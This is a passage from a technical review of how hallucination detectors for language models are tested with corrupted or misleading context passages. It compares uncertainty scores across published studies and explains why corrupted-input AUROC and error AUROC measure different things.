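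To choose a token, the model first divides each set's mass equally among its members. Each word gets 0.5 in both of the first two cases, so the entropy is 0.69 in both and only the width distinguishes them.

Llama2's 32,000 tokens can form far too many sets to use them all, so the researchers used only 8,000, which they made by clustering tokens with similar numerical representations, such as "cattle" and "sheep". In training, the model learns to give a belief of one to the correct token and to any cluster that contains it, and a belief of zero to everything else. A cluster's mass is its belief minus the masses of its members, so a model that fitted its training data perfectly would have a width of zero on that data. The width grows when the belief in a cluster exceeds the combined belief in its members.

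This limits what the width can detect. If a model is uncertain between "Edgar" and "Janet", the width reflects this only if the two names share a cluster or if some mass goes to the set containing the whole vocabulary. The researchers add that set as a correction when the predicted masses are invalid.

They fine-tuned ordinary and random-set versions of Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-2, but report the corruption test only for Llama2. Each of the two test sets had 500 samples. They describe the CoQA swap with the phrase "another question from the test sample", which could mean a question about the same story.

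The OpenBookQA swap of answer options differs from all four constructions in the table because it leaves the evidence in place and removes only the right option. However, the new options may also include a right answer. For example, the correct option for "The sun is responsible for" is "plants sprouting, blooming and wilting". If the new options came from the dataset's question about the causes of erosion, they would be soil, fish, rocks and weather, and "weather" would arguably be right.

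| Dataset | Model and score | Correct context | Incorrect context | Estimated AUROC (not in the paper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | Llama2, entropy | 0.39 ± 0.45 | 0.90 ± 0.80 | 0.71 |
| CoQA | Random-set Llama2, credal width | 0.13 ± 0.13 | 0.28 ± 0.21 | 0.73 |
| OpenBookQA | Llama2, entropy | 0.75 ± 0.59 | 1.10 ± 0.93 | 0.62 |
| OpenBookQA | Random-set Llama2, credal width | 0.00 ± 0.04 | 0.02 ± 0.08 | 0.59 |

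The last column extends the rough normal approximation for CoQA entropy to the other three rows. The ± values can safely be read as standard deviations, because if 0.13 were the standard error of 500 widths, their standard deviation would be 2.9, which is impossible when no width can exceed one.

The normal approximation is least accurate for the widths on OpenBookQA, where a mean of 0.00 with a standard deviation of 0.04 implies that nearly all the widths were close to zero and a few were much larger. Rounding alone could put the last estimate anywhere from 0.54 to 0.62, and skew could change it even more. Suppose 1% of the intact cases had a width of 0.4, 6% of the corrupted cases had a width of 0.34, and the rest had a width of zero. The means and standard deviations would round to the published figures, but the AUROC would be only 0.52.

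*Epistemic Deep Learning* claims that the random-set model's credal width separates the two conditions better than entropy does, but the published figures don't support this. The estimated separation is slightly better with width on CoQA and with entropy on OpenBookQA. The two scores also come from differently trained models, so even a clear difference could be due to the training rather than the score.

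Neither publication reports what the models wrote when the context was wrong, so how often they hallucinated is unknown. On the intact OpenBookQA questions, the paper reports accuracy of 83.2% for the ordinary Llama2 and 89.6% for the random-set version. Mubashar and colleagues saw "no real trend" between entropy and correctness for either model. The ordinary model's entropy rose when they replaced the answer options, but it barely distinguished the 84 questions the model got wrong from the 416 it got right. Credal width separated right from wrong answers somewhat better, though the paper gives no figure. Manchingal and colleagues later measured both kinds of separation with AUROC.

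### Questions the text cannot answer

Experimenters don't need to swap anything if their dataset already includes unanswerable questions. *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency* (2024), an early example, used three such datasets: CoQA and QuAC, which contain conversations about a text, and CondaQA, which tests the understanding of negation. The researchers took equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions and tested Llama 3 and Phi-3 models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters.

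Their score measures how much the passage helps the model predict the words of the question. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the researchers converted the output of every layer into token probabilities. They did this once with the passage $C$ and once without it, and added up the differences:

$$LI=\sum_{\ell}\bigl[H_\ell(Q\mid\varnothing)-H_\ell(Q\mid C)\bigr].$$

Here $H_\ell$ is the average of $-\log_2 p$ over the tokens of the question $Q$ at layer $\ell$. A low score means the passage does little to make the question predictable, as one would expect if the two are unrelated.

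The score's formula does not include the model's answer, so the score can flag a mismatch before the model writes anything, and it has the same value whether the model then abstains or invents an answer. An AUROC for separating unanswerable from answerable questions with this score is therefore purely a corrupted-input AUROC.

By that measure, the new score beat entropy, semantic entropy and the model's own rating of its answer on all three datasets. Semantic entropy did poorly. The new score took only 1.01 to 1.16 times as much compute as processing the input once. The researchers estimated that multiple at about 100 for semantic entropy, with 50 sampled answers and a long prompt of worked examples.

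But the score depended heavily on the instruction in the prompt. On 100 QuAC examples with the instruction "Is this question answerable?", the score averaged 0.322 for answerable questions and 0.321 for unanswerable ones. With "Do you like your answer?", the averages were 0.161 and −0.023. The instruction changed both the gap between the two groups and the general level of the scores, so a threshold set for one prompt may fail with another.

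The researchers also classified questions from SQuAD 2.0 and Natural Questions, a dataset of search queries. Without an instruction, the score reached an accuracy of 74.8% on SQuAD and 55.9% on Natural Questions. They argue that adding up all the layers is necessary, because using only the last layer gave 51.8% and 55.2%, and using only the first gave 26.1% and 17.0%. But if these are ordinary accuracies for a choice between two labels, reversing the first-layer method's labels would raise its accuracy on Natural Questions to 83%, far above the 55.9% reached with all the layers.

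The paper's fish story does not answer the question "Were they excited?" When asked whether the text could answer it, the model correctly replied that it could not. The model gave a wrong response when told to answer or say "don't know", and also when given no instruction. The first premise, that corrupted context makes the model hallucinate, can therefore hold for one prompt and fail for another with the same story and question.

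Abstentions also complicate the AUROC. On 100 QuAC examples with the instruction "Are you certain about the answer?", the score averaged 0.509 when the model rightly declined an unanswerable question and 0.467 when it correctly answered an answerable one. Wrong responses averaged 0.019 on answerable questions and −0.058 on unanswerable ones. The formula does not use the answer, so these differences must reflect which questions the model handled well. A hallucination detector should rate a justified abstention as safe, and this score does. But in a test of answerability, where unanswerable questions are the positives, a justified abstention lowers the AUROC because it is a positive that ranks among the negatives.

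### Right answers with an irrelevant passage

The reader model often answers correctly even when the answer is not in the passage. Liu and colleagues compared four conditions on 6,557 TriviaQA questions: no passage, the correct passage, an irrelevant passage, and a misleading passage in which a language model had replaced the correct answer with a wrong one. GPT-4o judged the answers against the reference answers.

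| Reader model | No passage | Correct | Irrelevant | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 74.9% | 90.6% | 72.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.8% | 88.8% | 57.9% | 35.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.1% | 83.3% | 51.6% | 34.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55.8% | 85.6% | 48.8% | 33.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 61.1% | 84.5% | 46.5% | 31.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 43.5% | 81.5% | 29.3% | 30.1% |

With an irrelevant passage, the models still answered 29% to 73% of the questions correctly. Every model did worse than with no passage, by between 2 percentage points (Gemma 2) and almost 15 (Llama 2 7B). Some of that loss may be abstentions, which the accuracies don't separate from false answers. Even with the correct passage, 9% to 19% of the answers were wrong.

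Given these figures, even a perfect error detector would get a surprisingly low AUROC in a corruption test. Such a detector would give every wrong answer a score of one and every right answer a score of zero. Gemma 2 gets 27.3% of answers wrong with irrelevant passages and 9.4% wrong with correct passages, so the detector's corrupted-input AUROC would be $(0.273+0.906)/2=0.59$. With Qwen 2.5 3B it would be 0.76. Any score that does better on this test must be responding to something other than wrong answers, such as the mismatch between passage and question.

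For four of the models, Liu and colleagues also checked whether a given measure was higher for each question with the correct passage than with the irrelevant one. The probability of the reference answer was higher with the correct passage for 77% of questions on average. It was not higher for the other 23%, perhaps because the model already knew the answer.

A second measure was the model's rating of its own confidence, from 0 to 100. The rating was higher with the correct passage for 79% of questions when the model gave it without first writing an answer, and for 66% when the model rated an answer it had written.

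The third measure uses the model's internal states. It compares each word of the answer with the parts of the passage the model attends to most, then subtracts an estimate of how much the model draws on parametric memory. It was higher with the correct passage for 84% of questions. It tracks how much the model uses the passage and was not designed to indicate whether an answer is true.

The results for stated confidence were much worse when the alternative was a misleading passage. Confidence was higher with the correct passage for only about 20% of questions, whether or not the model had written an answer first. The other 80% probably include many ties, where confidence was the same with both passages, because models tend to state round numbers and the researchers counted only strict increases. For the same reason, the 50% they use as a chance level does not apply to stated confidence.

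Irrelevant passages can reduce a model's accuracy even when they also lower its confidence. Llama 3 8B's confidence was lower with the irrelevant passage than with the correct one for 94% of questions, but its accuracy was still 13 points lower with irrelevant passages than with no passage. Liu and colleagues suspect that training rarely includes irrelevant context and that models therefore learn to rely on whatever text they receive.

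### Flips behind a stable average

More recent models lose less accuracy to irrelevant text, at least on average. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tested eight models on up to 500 questions from each of four datasets: the multiple-choice exams MMLU-Pro and GPQA, and Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, which require written answers. None of the questions needs a passage. The researchers placed about 10,000 tokens of words made of random letters before each question, so the added text could neither contain the answer nor suggest a wrong one.

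The researchers sampled 20 answers per question without the extra text and 20 with it, two for each of ten random texts. Average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 points for GPT-5.4, but accuracy on individual questions changed much more. They measured this by the average absolute change per question and the average drop among the worst-affected 10% of questions. With 20 samples, some change appears by chance, so they estimated that amount by resampling the answers without extra text and subtracted it.

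GPT-4.1's average accuracy on MMLU-Pro did not change, but its accuracy on individual questions moved up or down by an average of 4.3 points, and the worst tenth of questions lost 19.7 points. The figures would be nearly the same if, out of 100 questions, ten became 20 points less likely to be answered correctly, ten became 20 points more likely, and 80 stayed the same. The largest drop in the study was 53.2 points, for Mistral Large 3 on the worst tenth of GPQA questions. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA as a whole when given meaningless text.

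Like random letters, random web pages and series of unrelated questions made GPT-5.4's answers unstable, and even ten tokens of meaningless words had some effect. The questions affected by each type of text overlapped only partly, with an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro. The correlation between different models was zero. An experimenter who uses new irrelevant passages or a different reader model should therefore expect some of the affected questions to be different.

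Letting the model reason before it answers reduces the problem. When the researchers prompted GPT-4.1 to work step by step on MMLU-Pro, the average change per question fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points, and the drop in the worst tenth fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points.

In a corruption test, answers that improve matter as much as answers that get worse. If irrelevant text turns a wrong answer into a right one, labelling the case by its context will mark the right answer as the hallucination. Average accuracy alone in the two conditions won't reveal these cases, because they cancel against answers that got worse.

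Zhang and colleagues also asked whether the model's uncertainty without the extra text predicts which answers will change. They measured this uncertainty as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of correct answers. This measure is largest when the model is right half the time, and it requires the answer key, so a deployed detector could not use it. When they measured uncertainty and change from separate samples, the correlation between uncertainty and the size of the change was a modest 0.21. Uncertainty was almost unrelated to whether the answers got better or worse.

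## Context that supports a wrong answer

A misleading context, unlike an answer-free one, answers the question. The doctored library article gives 1575 as the opening year as plainly as the original gives 1475. A model can copy a clear answer from either version, and it may be equally certain with both.

### Making a false passage

The older method swaps the answer for something of the same kind. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, replace every occurrence of a question's answer in a passage that contains it. They use only questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organization or location, because a replacement of the same type will usually still make sense. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) lists the kinds of replacement they used: an entity of a similar type, one from the same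 corpus, one chosen by popularity, or an alias of the original answer. An alias leaves the passage true, so it can show whether a model reacts to a change of wording alone.

For many questions, the correct answer in a passage cannot be cleanly replaced with a false one. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, wrote a program that shifts years by 10, 20 or 30, changes other whole numbers by 10% to 30%, and replaces names with names of the same type from other passages. It also replaces repeated mentions and aliases, then searches the edited passage for the original answer. The program produced an acceptable false passage for only 202 of 500 questions from Natural Questions and 330 of 500 from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two passages. These questions were easier than the rest. When the models were given the right passages, their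 accuracy was 23 points higher on these questions in Natural Questions and 11 points higher in HotpotQA.

A text search cannot find indirect clues. If the library article also mentioned a 500th anniversary in 1975, changing 1475 to 1575 would leave a contradiction. Setiawan therefore had 200 edited passages rated by hand, but by only one person. That rater judged 59% fluent, 28% borderline and 13% broken. In one borderline passage, the program changed the football coach Don Shula to Linda Warren but left "Shula retired" in the next sentence. In a broken one, it replaced the Dutch Empire with Samuel Adams Brewery as Indonesia's opponent.

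A language model can write a false passage that shows no signs of editing, but the experimenter then has less control over what changes besides the answer. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini the question and the right answer, and asked it for a short made-up context leading to a plausible wrong answer. This context may differ from the original passage in length and style as well as in the answer.

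A generated passage may also fail to mislead. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a check for whether a passage contradicts the right answer, supports the intended wrong answer, and states that wrong answer word for word. A passage stating only that the library did not open in 1475 would meet just the first condition, because it contradicts the right year without offering another.

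### Why uncertainty may fall

Suppose the model, asked closed-book, gives 1475 a probability of 0.5 and two other years 0.3 and 0.2, for an entropy of 1.03. With the original article, it gives 1475 a probability of 0.9 and one other year 0.1, and the entropy drops to 0.33. If the doctored article is equally convincing, the model gives 1575 a probability of 0.9 and 1475 a probability of 0.1. The entropy is again 0.33, so this score can't be used to distinguish the two articles.

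Parametric memory can counteract this effect. If the model learned 1475 well in training, it may assign a probability of 0.6 to 1575 and 0.4 to 1475, for an entropy of 0.67. That is higher than with the original article but lower than with no article. Under the rules of Soudani and colleagues, uncertainty should be higher when a context contradicts the model's answer. Those rules cover cases where the answer stays the same, but here the model changes its answer to match the context.

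*LODESTAR* (2026), which proposes a way of choosing among retrieved passages, reports a mean entropy at the first token of the answer of 1.22 with passages judged misleading and 1.33 with the other retrieved passages. A system that keeps the passage with the lowest entropy would therefore tend to pick misleading ones. The gap is small, and this is not a clean comparison of false passages with true ones, because the other passages probably include many that do not contain the answer. The proposed remedy is a learned prompt, inserted between the passage and the question and trained to raise entropy on misleading passages.

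### Confident errors

Zhou and colleagues compared models' answers with no context, correct context and misleading context, using 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-12B and Fanar1-9b, which specializes in Arabic. They counted a question as mostly right if more than 60% of a model's 15 answers were correct, and as mostly wrong if fewer than 40% were. With misleading context, the share of correct answers was close to zero for a large proportion of the questions.

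Their main uncertainty score uses the model's logits, which they treat as amounts of evidence for each token. If $a_1,\dots,a_K$ are the $K$ largest logits at one position, the *epistemic uncertainty* there is

$$EU=\frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k+1)}.$$

EU falls as the logits grow, whereas entropy depends only on the probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits of 20 and 18 give two tokens the same probabilities (0.88 and 0.12) as logits of 30 and 28. The entropy is 0.37 in both cases, but EU falls from 0.050 to 0.033.

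A second score, *aleatoric uncertainty*, is meant to reflect ambiguity in the data:

$$AU=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{a_k}{a_0}\bigl(\psi(a_k+1)-\psi(a_0+1)\bigr),$$

where $a_0$ is the sum of the $K$ logits and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. Because this formula compares the logits themselves, 20 and 18 look like almost equal support. AU is 0.68, nearly the maximum for two tokens.

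For each answer, Zhou and colleagues averaged the ten lowest token-level values of EU, which they had found to be the most indicative of several summaries. They then examined questions that the models mostly answered correctly without context but mostly incorrectly with a misleading context. A useful warning score would be higher for the wrong answers, but for Qwen and Gemma it was lower and less spread out. Fanar's scores also became more concentrated, though their average changed little. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, tested only on Natural Questions, had fairly stable scores. A workshop version of the study is titled *Uncertainty-Aware LLMs Fail to Flag Misleading Contexts* (2025).

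This comparison covers only questions on which the model followed the false passage. It leaves out those where the model kept its right answer or gave a mixture of answers, where a conflict between passage and memory would be most likely to raise uncertainty. It also uses the model's closed-book score as the baseline, whereas a corruption test compares the false passage with the correct one. Correct passages also lowered EU on questions where they changed the model's answers from mostly wrong to mostly right, so part of the fall may come from having any passage to copy. The experiment is good evidence that errors can come with low uncertainty, but it does not provide an AUROC for separating misleading contexts from correct ones.

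Zhou and colleagues also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal states whether an answer is correct. The version in the table below averages the internal states over selected tokens, such as those with the highest or lowest EU. The table compares its error AUROC with those of two simpler scores: the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and a combination of AU and EU.

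| Reader model | Score | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar1-9b | Log-probability | 0.597 | 0.774 | 0.757 |
| | AU and EU | 0.541 | 0.683 | 0.666 |
| | Probe | 0.734 | 0.765 | 0.833 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Log-probability | 0.591 | 0.774 | 0.635 |
| | AU and EU | 0.642 | 0.773 | 0.565 |
| | Probe | 0.761 | 0.786 | 0.699 |
| Gemma3-12B | Log-probability | 0.545 | 0.806 | 0.683 |
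| | AU and EU | 0.489 | 0.611 | 0.791 |
| | Probe | 0.733 | 0.818 | 0.786 |

The probe has a clear advantage on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and does about as well as log-probability on TriviaQA. The researchers tried several selections of tokens and reported the best, which somewhat overstates the probe's performance. The combination of AU and EU often detected even ordinary errors poorly, so AU and EU may not be the best scores for judging whether misleading contexts make uncertainty-based detection fail in general.

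In their abstract, Zhou and colleagues write that the probe captures changes in behaviour caused by context. But they ran these tests on questions without misleading passages, so we don't know whether the probe would detect an answer copied from a false passage.

### Missing evidence and false evidence

A model that abstains whenever its context is inadequate would be safe with both kinds of corruption. Setiawan tested for this behavior in three compressed models small enough to run on a home computer: Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In the benchmark, GRAB-RAG, each question appears under four conditions, with five passages in each. In the supportive condition, all five passages belong to the question and contain its answer. In the degraded condition, two of these are replaced by hard negatives, which are related passages without the answer. The missing condition has five hard negatives,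 and the misleading condition has four plus a passage with the answer swapped.

The models had to choose between answering and abstaining. With an explicit instruction to abstain if the context lacked enough information, they answered the following shares of the questions that allowed a clean swap:

| Reader model | Dataset | Evidence missing | Evidence misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Natural Questions | 1.0% | 43.1% |
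| | HotpotQA | 0.0% | 13.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 0.0% | 74.3% |
| | HotpotQA | 0.9% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural Questions | 0.0% | 71.3% |
| | HotpotQA | 0.0% | 19.4% |

The average for misleading evidence is 41.6%. For missing evidence, no figure exceeds 1%, although Setiawan's introduction gives a looser limit of 3%. Of the answers given with misleading evidence, 63% repeated the planted entity and only 3% were correct. Setiawan suggests that models abstained more on HotpotQA because a swap there can break the chain of facts linking the two passages. Leaving out the passages rated as broken hardly changed the results.

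Other instructions made less difference than the type of evidence. When the prompt allowed the models to abstain but didn't explain when they should, they answered 58.2% of the questions that came with misleading evidence. Asking them to reason first about whether the evidence was sufficient reduced this to 37.8%. It is understandable that they still answered some of these questions, because the edited passage contains enough information to answer, even though that information is wrong.

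Setiawan also tried comparing each answer with the model's closed-book answer and abstaining if a confident closed-book answer disagreed. This reduced the share of misleading cases answered to 13.3%, but it also reduced the share answered with supportive evidence from 79.3% to 33.4%. The models' closed-book accuracy was only 12% on the questions with clean swaps, so when the two answers disagreed, the closed-book one was often wrong. A variant used a separate model to check whether any passage contradicted the closed-book answer. With Llama on Natural Questions, it discarded 30.5% of the answers Llama would otherwise have got right from supportive evidence. When Setiawan replaced the closed-book answer with the true answer in this check, that loss fell to 1.1%.

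The models also stated their confidence from 0 to 100. Under the explicit instruction, expected calibration error was 0.416 with supportive evidence, 0.692 with missing evidence and 0.739 with misleading evidence. These errors do not establish Setiawan's conclusion that misleading context makes a model "sure" of its wrong answer, because they count a correct abstention as correct, so low confidence alongside one adds to the error. With missing evidence, nearly every response was a correct abstention, so an error of 0.692 implies an average stated confidence of about 31 out of 100. The models were probably expressing low confidence in having an answer, which is sensible.

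The same problem is most extreme in the closed-book comparison. The rule sets confidence to zero whenever it makes a model abstain, and its calibration error with missing evidence was 0.950. Setiawan's formula sorts confidence into ten bins and uses each bin's midpoint, which is 0.05 for the lowest. A system that always abstained correctly with zero confidence would therefore have an error of exactly 0.95. With misleading evidence, the error combines such abstentions with confident wrong answers. Separating them would require the average confidence of the wrong answers alone.

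### False passages and inapplicable ones

A passage can also mislead without containing anything false. If the question is about California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015, a passage giving the wage on January 1, 2016 is true but does not apply. *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of passage with a false one that gave the 2016 wage as the wage for 2015. Both passages pointed to the same wrong option in a multiple-choice question. The other options were the right answer, two more wrong answers and "Insufficient information".

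The dataset has 959 questions about wages, entities with the same name, and facts that vary by time or place. Each false passage is a copy of the correct one with only the answer changed. Two language models flagged possible faults in 266 items, and a human reviewer removed 64 of these. In a final sample of 150, two annotators agreed that 149 met all the criteria.

Wang and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. To measure how often a passage displaced a right answer, they considered only the items each model answered correctly closed-book, between 388 and 512 of the 959. The false passage led models to the wrong option on 75.4% of these items, compared with 29.3% for the true but inapplicable passage. OLMo-2-13B raised the second figure considerably by choosing the wrong option on 72.8% of its items, while the other five models averaged 20.6%.

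Some of the correct closed-book answers were probably lucky guesses, so on a subset of 200 questions the researchers also required a model to answer correctly with the options in three different orders. The false passage then misled models 55.3% of the time, down from 71.1%, and the inapplicable passage 18.4% of the time, down from 27.7%. Models seem to resist misleading passages more when they know the answer reliably.

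Adding the correct passage cut the error rate to 0.9% when the other passage was inapplicable, but only to 21.0% when it was false. Models chose the wrong option on 38.1% of items when the false passage came first and on 3.9% when the correct one did. The first passage was also the one nearest the question in these prompts, so either position or closeness could explain the difference. If a search system returns both passages, whether the model answers correctly may therefore depend on how the system ranks them.

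### When a model keeps its own answer

Earlier studies disagree about how often models follow a passage that contradicts what they learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares two results. Models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time in experiments by Longpre and colleagues, but followed the passage about 96% of the time in a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues. Jeripity Venkata proposes that the quality of the passages explains the difference. Longpre and colleagues swapped entities, which can leave details that fit only the original answer, while Xie and colleagues used fluent text written to support the false one. Jeripity Venkata did not test this explanation directly, and the two studies also used different models.

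The new experiments used 450 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions about entities of varying fame. The questions were divided into three equal groups by the entities' Wikipedia page views. In one condition, one false sentence came before the question. In another, the model first answered the question in its own words, and the user then presented the same false sentence as a new source that contradicted the answer. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer in the groups with the fewest and most page views.

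| Reader model | Sentence alone, obscure | Sentence alone, well known | After own answer, obscure | After own answer, well known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

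When models saw only the false sentence, a fact's fame made little difference except in Llama. Once they had given an answer, all the models resisted the false sentence more on well-known facts, though barely so in Gemini. Fame was measured by page views, which are only a rough guide to what a model knows. Closed-book accuracy ranged from 40% to 62%, so some of the answers that models kept were wrong. The program drew the false answers at random, so some were absurd, such as an Assyrian king as the father of the American senator Rand Paul.

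Instructions had a larger effect than fame. On 100 of the questions, every model followed the false sentence essentially every time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed it 6% of the time, Claude 8%, Gemini 12%, Llama 51% and DeepSeek 71%.

Even without a prior answer, a model can reject a false claim about a well-known fact if the claim is implausible enough. In *When to Trust Context*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) altered passages by increasing amounts, for instance changing the year of a census from 2006 to 1966 or 2106. They first sampled 32 closed-book answers per question to measure how often the model was right without the passage. When at least 85% of those answers were right, the model followed the passage less often as the change became more blatant. When few or none were right, it still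 followed the passage more than 70% of the time after the most extreme changes.

Like the condition with the sentence alone, most corruption tests put the passage directly before the question and do not ask for a prior answer. A subtle false passage should then override most of what a model knows. A crude one may change the model's answers about obscure facts but not familiar ones. If the uncertainty score fell for the obscure facts and rose for the familiar ones, the AUROC across both could be close to 0.5.

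### Is repeating a false passage a hallucination?

The answer "1575" is false but faithful to the doctored article, so whether it counts as a hallucination depends on the standard used. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) proposes that an evaluation specify a *conflict policy*, a rule for which source prevails when sources disagree. If retrieved documents override what the model learned in training, "1575" is the right output and "1475" is the hallucination. The labels are reversed if established facts override the documents.

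*HalluLens* (2025) argues for keeping hallucination separate from factuality. It proposes judging hallucination against the training data and the input context, and factuality against the state of the world. When the article in the context is doctored, the answer "1575" agrees with the context but conflicts with the training data, so this definition also needs a rule about which one prevails.

The prompts in these experiments often contain such a rule. Zhou and colleagues told their models to answer only with facts from the sources. Setiawan also told models to answer only from the context, and to abstain only when it lacked sufficient information. A model that repeated the planted entity was arguably following its instructions, although Setiawan counts every answer to a misleading context as a hallucination, even a correct one. About a third of the answers were neither the planted entity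 nor the correct answer, and these are more clearly errors.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this conflict in their test of an instruction to rely only on applicable context and not correct it from outside knowledge. When the only passage is false, they list the wrong option as the response that the instruction prescribes. Models chose it on 69.4% of items, down from 75.4% without the instruction. The decline was a failure to follow the instruction, even though it made the models' answers more truthful.

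If hallucination means a faithfulness error, a repeated false passage counts against the first premise, and a low uncertainty score is appropriate because the text supports the answer. If it means a factuality error, the first premise still holds, but Zhou and colleagues' results are a problem for the third, because uncertainty can fall when the model makes the error.

Some researchers reserve the word "hallucination" for errors stated with unwarranted confidence. An answer copied from a false passage is a confident error, but its confidence is unwarranted only if the model had reason to distrust the passage. A model has such a reason if it reliably gives the library's opening year as 1475 closed-book, but not if it never learned the year.

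True but inapplicable passages largely avoid this dispute. If a model reports California's 2016 minimum wage as the wage for 2015, its answer is both false and unsupported by the passage, so the first premise holds for that answer under either definition. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, however, models made this kind of error on only 29.3% of the items they knew closed-book. They still chose the right answer on 56.8% and abstained on 12.2%.

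## Corrupted inputs and wrong answers as different targets

The second premise lets the experimenter use the label "corrupted" in place of "hallucinated". Sorting cases by both the state of the context and the correctness of the answer helps show when the two labels disagree. In the examples below, the model is asked when the Vatican Library formally opened, and the corrupted context is an unrelated story.

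| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intact context | The model reads the article and answers "1475" | The model reads the article but gives the year of another event in it |
| Corrupted context | The model answers "1475" from parametric memory | The model answers "1820" |

Corrupted-input AUROC measures how well the uncertainty score separates corrupted cases from intact ones, while error AUROC measures how well it separates wrong answers from correct ones. They measure the same thing only if every intact case gets a correct answer and every corrupted case gets a wrong one.

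The columns here record factuality, not faithfulness. Abstentions fit neither column, although a scoring script may count them as wrong.

### An older version of the distinction

Researchers who study classifiers have long treated these as separate targets. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Hendrycks and Gimpel considered the related problems of detecting examples that a classifier has labelled wrongly and detecting out-of-distribution examples. Out-of-distribution examples come from a different source than the training data, such as another image dataset.

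They used the same score for both problems, the probability of the classifier's top class, which tended to be higher for correctly classified examples than for misclassified or out-of-distribution ones. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes the score as a baseline that was still hard to beat.

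A corruption test resembles out-of-distribution detection because the experimenter supplies the unusual inputs and knows which they are. However, being corrupted can be a less reliable sign of error than being out-of-distribution. A classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog" must be wrong about a picture of a handwritten digit, but the library question has the same right answer whichever story comes before it, so a model may still answer it correctly when the context is corrupted.

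### How far the targets can differ

Suppose a model answers a share $e_0$ of intact cases and a share $e_1$ of corrupted cases wrongly. In a random pair of one corrupted and one intact case, a perfect error detector gives the corrupted case the higher score if its answer is wrong and the other is right. The two cases tie if both answers are wrong or both are right. Counting ties as one half, the detector's corrupted-input AUROC is

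$$e_1(1-e_0)+\tfrac12\bigl[e_1e_0+(1-e_1)(1-e_0)\bigr]=\tfrac12+\frac{e_1-e_0}{2}.$$

If the model gets 20% of intact cases and 70% of corrupted cases wrong, a detector that flags every wrong answer and no right ones has an AUROC of 0.75 for identifying corrupted cases. When a test has equal numbers of corrupted and intact cases, this value is also the share of cases on which the two labels agree, meaning the case is either corrupted and wrong or intact and right. Here, 70% of corrupted cases are wrong and 80% of intact cases are right, which averages to 75%.

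The formula assumes a score that depends only on whether the answer is right. A real score also ranks answers within the wrong group and within the right group. If corrupted cases always ranked above clean ones within each group, the corruption AUROC in the example would be 0.94, and if they always ranked below, it would be 0.56. The error AUROC is 1.0 in both cases.

Now consider a perfect corruption detector, which gives every corrupted case a score of one and every intact case a score of zero. With equal numbers of each, 78% of the wrong answers come from corrupted cases, compared with 27% of the right answers. The error AUROC is then

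$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\left(\frac{e_1}{e_0+e_1}-\frac{1-e_1}{2-e_0-e_1}\right)\approx 0.75.$$

This figure depends on the mix of cases. On intact cases alone, every score is zero and the error AUROC is 0.5. A score can therefore appear to detect errors in a mixed test set when it only detects swapped stories.

### A study that measures both

Manchingal and colleagues report both kinds of AUROC, and in an appendix they call answer correctness and the detection of corrupted inputs "distinct evaluation targets". Their method, the credal large language model, uses five fine-tuned versions of the same model. An answer's lower and upper probabilities are the lowest and highest probabilities that any of the five versions gives it. The system returns a single answer if that answer's lower probability exceeds the upper probability of every alternative. Otherwise it returns every answer except those whose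 upper probability is below another answer's lower probability.

For example, if the five versions assign one answer probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8 and another from 0.1 to 0.3, the system returns only the first. If the ranges are 0.3 to 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.6, they overlap and the system returns both answers.

With free-form answers, versions may disagree only about wording. In the paper's worked example, a passage about Diwali mentions special holiday meals, and the question is what families make for the event. The probability of "special" as the first token ranges from 0.029 to 0.938, mainly because some versions prefer "Special" with a capital letter. At this level, four tokens remain possible and the system can't choose between them.

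The system therefore writes out complete answers and groups those that all five versions judge equivalent. In the Diwali example, all the answers fall into one group, with a total probability between 0.776 and 0.872. The remaining probability belongs to answers the system did not write out. If $P_m(c)$ is the probability that version $m$ gives to group $c$, and $u_m$ is its unexplored probability, the bounds are

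$$\underline P(c)=\min_m P_m(c),\qquad \overline P(c)=\max_m\,[P_m(c)+u_m].$$

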